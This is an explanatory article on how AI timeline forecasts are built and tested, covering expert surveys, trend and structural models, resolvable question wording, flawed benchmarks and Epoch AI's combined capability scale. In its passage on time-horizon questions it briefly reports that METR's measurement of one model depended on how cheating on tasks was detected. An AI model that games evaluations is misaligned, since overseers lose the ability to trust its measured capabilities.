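# Testing AI Timeline Forecasts: Benchmarks, Empirical Models and the Prediction of New Capabilities

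## What timeline models predict and why they are hard to test

An AI timeline is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. Much of the debate concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters usually work with narrower milestones. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Another is AI that can take over the research companies do to build better AI. A timeline model is an explicit procedure that turns data and assumptions into a probability distribution over the date of such a milestone, for example "8% by 2030, 47% by 2050". The most quoted figure is the median, the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

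These figures have changed a lot in a short time. In a review for the RAND Corporation, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates over five years. (Language models drafted most of the review's text and RAND's researchers checked it.) The fact that all three shifted in the same direction does not show whether any of the dates is right.

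### Three sources of dates

Expert judgement comes from surveys, forecasting platforms and small teams of practised forecasters. Surveys became more influential in the 2010s, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom used them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to argue that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Experts can weigh considerations that nobody has put into an equation, but the result depends on who answers. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critical history of such predictions, argues that belief in a coming "Singularity" was widespread in the AI community of the time and that Bostrom's surveys, which possibly over-represented this belief, made it seem scientific. The answers are also unstable. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar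 survey from 2022. Whatever caused the change, a median that can move that far in a year cannot reliably predict the date to within a decade.

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster takes a quantity with past data, estimates its growth and calculates the year in which it will cross a threshold. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the speed of computers and of the brain to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Newer extrapolations use AI systems' test scores or their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a system completes with a stated probability. The method is simple, but it is easy to extend a trend too far. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives an example in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Revenue at the leading AI companies was near $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually,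 and six more years of that growth would bring it to $100 trillion, most of world output, around the end of 2031. The group gives this calculation some weight but concedes that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off.

Structural models represent the causes of progress: computing power, researchers' labour, better algorithms and AI's help with its own development. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain and when someone could afford it. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's contribution to AI research. Such a model can show growth slowing when money or chips run short, or speeding up once AI does part of the research, which extrapolating a straight line cannot. But it also requires more assumptions. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's parameters are based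 on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

A single forecast may contain all three. The AI Futures Project takes its central trend from time horizons and puts it into equations for research progress, and its forecasters then adjust the output by judgement. In December 2025 one of them, Eli Lifland, moved the model's median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he could not identify and a possible shortage of training data.

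### The 2023 Epoch AI review

In January 2023 Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, published *Literature Review of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Timelines*. They compared five models with five judgement-based forecasts and asked Epoch AI's staff how much they trusted each.

Cotra's biological anchors was one of the models. Another, Davidson's "semi-informative priors", leaves technical detail aside and starts from how long AI research has gone without reaching its goal. It builds on Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures in a row. With one attempt a year from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives about a 1.5% chance of success in 2021. Davidson replaced the rule's starting chance of one half, which is far too high for a new field, and varied the definition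 of an attempt. The remaining models extrapolate the number of major discoveries, the date at which computers could emulate a scanned human brain, and the spacing of past leaps in economic growth. The judgement-based forecasts came from a survey of 738 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the forecasting platform Metaculus, the forecasting team Samotsvety, and the personal estimates of Cotra and of Holden Karnofsky, who first defined transformative AI.

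| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Leaps in economic growth | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Count of discoveries | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
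| **Judgement** | | | | | |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra, personal | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |

The forecasts define the milestone differently, and the reviewers interpolated some of the values, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are clear. Models built on the inputs to AI gave earlier dates than models built on historical base rates, and most of the judgements gave even earlier dates. When weighted by how much staff trusted each forecast, the models had a combined median of 2089 and the judgements had one of 2045. The reviewers warn that the models' result depends heavily on the weights and even more on the averaging method. None of the five models extrapolated AI systems' measured performance on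 tasks, which the AI Futures Project later used as evidence.

### Why a date is hard to test

Biological anchors has a median arrival date of 2052 for transformative AI, while semi-informative priors puts the probability of arrival by 2100 at only 20%. Their probabilities of arrival by 2030 are close, at 8% and 6%, so waiting until then would provide little evidence about which model is better. An observer who found the two equally credible in 2023 should weight them 49.5 to 50.5 if transformative AI has not arrived by 2030, and 57 to 43 if it has.

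More waiting would help, but AGI will arrive at most once, so a forecaster can't check probabilities against many outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days can count how many were wet. Sarma and colleagues add that skill on short-range, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant and vague ones. The AI Futures Project thinks that the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who in about 2000 each predicted AGI for the late 2020s, have held up well, but that judgment rests on current expectations, not on a known arrival date. Investors and governments also react to forecasts, which can bring AGI closer or push it away, so a forecast may fail partly because people believed it.

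Forecasters therefore test what they can already measure. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. A dated forecast claims that a measured quantity will reach a certain level by a certain year, and that the milestone will follow when it does. Todd's comparison is evidence about the first claim. Accurate forecasts of measured progress support an early date for the milestone only if the second claim is also true.

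Time horizons may not predict when AI will automate research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that they are unsure which time horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to their Automated Coder milestone, at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that systems manage far shorter tasks in real research than their benchmark results imply, and that the gap is widening. If so, a forecast of time horizons could be accurate and still mislead about the automation of research. People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that those who expected it before 2030 tended to predict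 higher scores, but notes that expecting it later need not mean expecting slow progress on benchmarks.

Because the link is so uncertain, a change in how a group models it can affect the group's forecast more than a year's evidence does. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its median for full coding automation three to five years later, and attributed more of the change to better modelling than to new data. By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had moved back towards earlier dates and thought AI research was likely to be automated in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecast because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

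The data behind the first claim are also sparse. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems and found only seven with both a public estimate of training computation and a time horizon measured by METR. Relating computation to time horizons requires both figures. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lacked a public computation estimate. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a measured time horizon. One METR programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. Costa did not attempt a census, so these proportions describe only the sample.

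### Three things called benchmarks

In most writing about AI, "benchmark" means a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. A well-known example is MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so MMLU is saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

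A forecasting benchmark compares forecasts, or the models that produce them, on a fixed set of questions, data cut-off dates, baselines and scoring rules. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many capability benchmarks on one scale, contains a single test of this kind, in which a projection from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. A forecasting benchmark would compare rival methods on many such tests, using the same data.

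Some forecasting tests measure how well AI systems themselves make predictions. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters on questions about politics, finance and other subjects, and *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) makes the comparison in simulated worlds. A high score on these benchmarks is evidence that an AI system predicts well, but not that a given timeline model is sound.

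One question can involve all three. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) asked language models to predict future scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions. GPT-5.4 predicted that scores without tools would rise from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027. The exam is a capability benchmark, and predicting its scores tests an AI system as a forecaster. When the date comes, a forecasting benchmark could include the same prediction alongside those made by people or calculated from equations.

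### Growth, loss and curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For leading models, it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. At fourfold growth a year, it doubles every six months. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would grow to an eight-hour working day in three doublings, or 21 months.

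In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. The pretraining loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. If the model gives the right word a probability of one half, the loss on that word is 1 bit, and if it gives one quarter, the loss is 2 bits. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to compute and data. In the simplest form, a power law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same percentage. If that were 10%, a loss of 3 bits would fall to 2.7 after one tenfold increase and to 2.43 after two. Scaling laws help companies plan training runs, but they don't directly predict downstream performance, which is how well the model performs on tasks.

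Task scores need a different curve because they cannot pass 100%. The usual choice is the S-shaped logistic curve, in which the odds of success grow by a constant factor, so the score climbs slowly, then fast, then slowly again. If the odds triple each year, a score of 10% becomes 25%, then 50%, 75% and 90%. A straight line through the first two scores gives 40% for the third year, which is too low, and a line through the third and fourth gives 100% for the fifth, which is too high.

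All these tools need scores that change from model to model. Emergence is the appearance of an ability in larger or later models that smaller or earlier ones did not show on the measure used. Researchers dispute whether the jumps come from the models or from the scoring, but in either case a forecaster who has only scores of zero has no trend to extrapolate. Suppose a model answers none of 100 questions correctly. Its true success rate might be 0.01%, or it might be 3%, which would produce a score of zero about one time in twenty. If the odds of success triple each year, a line of models starting at 3% reaches 50% in about three years, while one starting at 0.01% takes more than eight. The forecaster also cannot estimate the rate of growth from zeros alone.

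Anyone who builds or judges a timeline forecast first has to define the milestone, so that people can later agree whether it has happened, and measure what current systems can do. They then extrapolate that measure with its uncertainty and try to anticipate abilities it does not yet capture. Only then can they convert capability into a date, check the inputs (especially how much AI already speeds up AI research), and score the forecast against what happened.

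## Defining the milestone and writing questions that can be resolved

A resolvable question has a measure, a date, a source for the answer and a resolution rule, which tells the judge how to settle unclear cases. For example, "Will AI be transformative by 2040?" has a date but lacks the other three.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in spring 2026 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents placed AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity, a "technology of the century", at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave an average of 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Their probability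 of transformative AI by 2040 is therefore 70% if the threshold is Level 8, but 35% if it is Level 9. Comparing AI to the industrial revolution does not establish which threshold to use.

In their review, Sarma and colleagues point out that AI may become capable of the work, enter widespread use and transform society at different times. Most timeline forecasts are about capability, which also needs a measure. The review suggests that governments should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, but a forecasting question based on this threshold would have to specify how to calculate the percentage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but at only 35% of those that would take four to eight. Because the success rate differed with task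 length, counting tasks would give a different percentage from counting working hours. The rate also differed by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

### Competing definitions

| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI automates AI research, if nobody deliberately slows progress | Likely in 2027 |
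| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | One system passes four set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" AI | July 2026 | One system meets harder criteria, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
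| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Same as for LEAP superforecasters | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The Metaculus medians come from the platform's own list of AGI questions. They can be stable for months. For example, Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the "first general" page in March 2026, when the median was September 2032.

Metaculus tries to avoid arguments about intelligence by naming specific tests. An early version of its "weakly general" question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a system to pass a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award, and to score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. The system must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's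 Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. Either a public demonstration or a credible statement by the developers resolves the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts of his choice vote. This version also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, a limit that outsiders can hardly check for a model trained on much of the internet.

These precise tests have created a different problem. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) relayed a claim by the business-school professor Ethan Mollick that GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each passed one of the four tests, which left only the Atari game. This would not resolve the question, which requires a single system to pass all four. But if Mollick is right, the resolution date may now depend on when somebody gets a modern model to play the game and publishes the result.

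LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same report gives another definition, under which AI must outperform "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no mention of a cost limit. A system that outperforms 90% of professionals in each occupation, but not the best ones, could therefore meet the main definition without meeting the one in the footnote.

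LEAP's panel also votes on whether the milestone has arrived. This guarantees an answer, but it means people are forecasting the panel's vote. If panelists expect a quarter of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress was rapid, that doesn't mean they see a 25% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report because of an error involving this kind of question.

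The AI Futures Project has no outside judge to decide when its Automated Coder milestone has been reached. The milestone depends on whether a company prefers its engineers or its coding tools, and no company publishes that preference. The project uses "AGI" for a later stage, when AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### How much of the spread comes from wording

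The medians in the table span 89 years, and 69 of those years separate the two answers from the AI Impacts survey. Sarma and colleagues attribute this gap to the fact that full automation of labour requires deployment as well as capability. However, the questionnaire's instructions for both milestones were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to fill every occupation. The gap probably comes more from the wording than from beliefs about AI.

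Even when the definition stays the same, asking for the probability by a given year can produce a different median from asking for the year at a given probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate framing effects at 10 to 15 years, about as large as the change in the survey's median between 2022 and 2023.

Attaching a condition to a question has a smaller effect on the forecast, and one that is easier to calculate. LEAP's experts gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so the unconditional probability by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Their conditional probability reaches 75% in 2065, which is 60% unconditionally. A straight line between 40% in 2050 and 60% in 2065 reaches 50% in about 2057. Removing the condition therefore delays the median by roughly seven years, though this is an approximation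 because the medians of a group's answers don't multiply exactly.

The AI Futures Project forecasts on the condition that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. It settled on this condition in 2026, when it noticed that its documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had been assuming none. The choice of condition can make a large difference. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance that a slowdown will prevent it from arriving by then, the unconditional probability is 45%, which moves the median from before 2030 to after it.

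Experts would still disagree a lot if questions had standard wording. In the first LEAP working paper, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analyzed forecasts from experts who had all answered the same questions. They found that about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even with LEAP's single definition of AGI, the experts' dates for a 25% and a 75% chance of AGI, 2039 and 2065, are 26 years apart.

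### Indicators that come before the milestone

Forecasters also ask about quantities they can observe sooner. Those that bear most directly on the milestone tend to be the hardest to measure. For the automation of AI research, the main candidate indicators compare roughly as follows.

| Indicator | How directly it bears on the milestone | How reliably people can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Very directly | Poorly: estimates vary widely and rely on company data |
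| Task length | Fairly directly, if the tasks resemble research | Well for short tasks, poorly for the longest |
| Test scores | Indirectly | Well, while the test and set-up stay the same |
| Adoption | Indirectly, since use can grow faster than results | Well, where companies publish usage |
| Revenue | Least directly, since it also depends on prices and demand | Well, where companies publish accounts |

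Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work. Anthropic's threshold is for AI to speed up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and in August 2026 it said that its models had not reached this. METR then examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI) that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. But if AI accounts for only 80% of the extra progress, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times, below the threshold. People can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic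 has crossed the threshold even if they accept METR's central estimate. They also cannot fully check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

A survey inside OpenAI comes closer to the Automated Coder definition. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Automated Coder would correspond to an answer near 100% for software engineers. The question is hypothetical and OpenAI is reporting on itself, but repeating the question each year would show whether the answers are approaching that level.

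Task length is easier to compare between companies, but it is less reliable for the longest tasks, because METR has few of them and often estimates how long people would need instead of timing them. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. METR has since added tasks that require more judgement. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Such tasks are more like research, but people have to score them, which makes the results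 harder to reproduce.

Usage figures are precise, but they measure spending. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, 62% more than in September, yet this does not mean that research became 62% faster.

Forecasters can also ask directly how much an indicator should change their minds. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) gave eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical evaluation results and asked how fast AI would then progress. If someone's forecast barely changes with the hypothetical result, that person thinks the indicator has little bearing on the milestone.

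### How questions break after people write them

Even test scores can be unreliable, because a test can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, at least 82 of the audited problems (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 problems could therefore score as low as about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. If a question asked when a model would reach 95%, the answer might depend on when a model had memorised enough of the expected solutions.

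In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. A question from 2025 about "the score on FrontierMath Tier 4" could now refer to either version. If some answers in the original key were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored below 100% on the first version. Each problem in the corrected tier is worth 2.3 percentage points, so a threshold of 97% allows one mistake and a threshold of 98% allows none.

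A score can also be ambiguous even when the problems are sound. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, and software called a harness connects the model to them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its launch in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. A question asking whether any model would pass 90% that year could reasonably be resolved either way unless it named the harness. The Standard harness is neutral, so it is better for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter harness may be closer to what a customer can achieve with OpenAI's own tools.

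Published figures also change. A draft that news organisations received before the launch listed Astra's higher score as 98.6%. After the launch, OpenAI changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. A resolution rule therefore needs to specify when the judge reads the page.

### Rewriting a question about time horizons

Suppose someone drafts this question: "Will the best AI model have an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours by the end of 2027?" The threshold is a good choice because the answer would help to distinguish between two growth rates. In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach about 22 hours by the end of 2027, and if it doubled every four months, about 96 hours.

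LEAP asked a similar question about the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. METR published the Mythos result three days before that survey closed, so only late respondents could have seen it. The new question should have a closing date, and each forecast should be dated.

The draft does not name a source, and METR is the obvious one. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures from METR, so it is not an independent backup. METR also changes its method. When it introduced version 1.1 of its task suite, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut to an 80% horizon of 45 hours would leave 36 hours and change the answer from yes to no.

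Naming version 1.1 in the question would prevent such changes, but the best models had nearly exhausted that suite by March 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, and METR's update that month added much longer tasks. It is better to use whichever version is current, even though METR could change it again before 2028.

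METR (2026) also found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. "The best AI model" is ambiguous because it may or may not include internal models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, but Anthropic showed METR three internal models that were better than anything Anthropic had released. A finished model may never become public, since OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

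The most awkward possibility is that METR publishes no figure. It updates its page when it has new measurements and promises no schedule. METR calculates time horizons from more than a hundred tasks, but METR (2026) used five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before release. The usual remedy is to cancel the question, but here that would bias the scoring. METR is most likely to lack a figure when models have become too capable for its tasks to measure, so cancelling would remove the cases in which people who expected fast progress were right.

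A better version would be:

> At noon UTC on 31 March 2028, will METR's results page show an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for an eligible model? A model is eligible if any paying customer could use it, without an invitation, by 31 December 2027. The judge will use METR's central estimate from the task suite that METR then labels as current, and will ignore later corrections. If METR gives several estimates because of cheating, the judge will use the one that counts cheating as failure. A lower bound of 40 hours or more resolves the question as yes. If METR gives only a smaller lower bound, or no estimate for any eligible model released in the second half of 2027, a majority of three people, named by the author before forecasting opens, will decide whether an eligible model would have reached 40 hours by METR's method. Forecasting closes on 30 June 2027.

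The three months after December give METR time to test late releases. The panel may still make mistakes, but forecasters know in advance who will decide and on what basis. The new wording also narrows the question by excluding internal models, which would be the first to speed up a company's own research. A forecaster who cares about that milestone needs a separate question about internal models, and resolving it would require the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR.

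## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Extrapolating AI progress requires a measure that can register improvement for many years, but Epoch AI finds that individual capability benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Its data on three mathematics tests show why. GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American high-school competition, and FrontierMath (here without its hardest tier) is much harder than either.

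| Model | Released | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Feb 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 91% | 7% | – |
| o1-mini (high) | Sept 2024 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | Jan 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Aug 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini tie on FrontierMath, although their scores on OTIS Mock AIME are 40 points apart. GPT-4 scores far above LLaMA-7B on GSM8K, but it is so close to the maximum that the test can barely measure how much better later models are. Each test separates models only within a narrow band of ability, so no single column can measure progress from LLaMA-7B to GPT-5. But the columns overlap. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini have results on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and several later models have results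 on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath.

### A capability, a difficulty and a slope

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses such overlaps to put models and benchmarks on one scale. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. Every AI model has a capability, *C*, and every benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is:

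> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

This is the logistic curve again, with capability in place of time. A model whose capability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* should score 50%, and a steeper slope *α* makes the score change faster around that point. Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals *α*(*C* − *D*).

Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, while model B scores 88% and 50%. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, a model's capability equals its log-odds on that benchmark. Model A's odds are 73 to 27, so its capability is about 1. By the same calculation, B's is about 2. Since B scores 50% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. Model A is one unit below that difficulty and has log-odds of about −2 on the hard benchmark, so the benchmark's slope is 2. If a third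 model has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 88%, its capability is 3, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the easy one.

Four scores determine four unknowns exactly in this example. The researchers had 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and 253 unknowns. No set of values could match every score, so they used least squares to find the closest fit, with a small penalty on extreme values. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so the researchers did not assume the steady rise in capability over time that they found.

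Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index now uses Bayesian estimation, which produces a range of plausible values for each model as well as a central one. In the index, benchmarks of equal difficulty can have different slopes. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the same improvement takes about two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI.

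### The zero and the unit

The scores alone cannot determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because the differences between them stay the same. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its index. As a result, those two models have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error applies to its position relative to them.

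Ratios of capability scores are therefore meaningless. On the WinoGrande scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which is 66% higher. On Epoch AI's scale, they score about 126 and 150, a difference of 19%. The relative sizes of gaps between scores stay the same when the zero or the unit changes, as they do when someone converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. But they depend on the choice of the logistic curve, which the researchers made mainly for simplicity.

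### What the researchers did with the scale

The researchers found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending this trend from October 2025 to October 2028 gave a capability of about 4.4, which they converted into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide partly because small errors in capability become large errors in the time horizon. Under their conversion formula, an extra 0.3 units of capability triples the horizon.

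The researchers deliberately started their test projection at the worst possible moment, September 2024, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that later advanced the frontier in this test was a reasoning model. The projection still fell only slightly short of actual progress, which is encouraging, but one cut-off date cannot show how large the errors usually are.

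The researchers also estimated algorithmic progress, meaning how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. They first looked at Meta's three Llama families, each with four models that share a training recipe but differ in size. In these families, ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on average. Among leading models, capability rose by about 0.30 units a year beyond what extra compute explained. These figures imply that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, because the effect of compute differs between families. The central estimate is fourfold using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone. Measuring capability over a longer period doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from having only 12 suitable models.

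The researchers tested whether the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration by simulating models whose progress doubled in speed. With moderate noise in the data, their method detected the change within two to three months. However, it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If an acceleration had a 10% chance of occurring and the method never missed one, a detection would raise the probability to only about 23%. On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units per year. This was a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the doubling the researchers required for a detection.

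### Whether equal gaps mean equal progress

Claiming that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, on which equal differences represent equal amounts of what is being measured. Epoch AI claims something similar for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticizes the common practice of plotting benchmark scores over time and doing arithmetic on them to find speed-ups. Critics of capability scales go further and argue that no existing measure of AI capability, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, is an interval scale. If they are right, claims that progress has become faster or slower have no fixed meaning.

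The mathematics supports them. In the earlier example, the three models had capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. If we replace every capability *C* with e^*C* and every difficulty *D* with e^*D*, the models have capabilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and the second step is almost three times as large as the first. Yet the rewritten formula, score = 1 / (1 + (difficulty / capability)^*α*), predicts exactly the same scores as before, so benchmark results cannot show which version is right. More generally, changing the scale can make any series that keeps rising straight, accelerating or slowing down.

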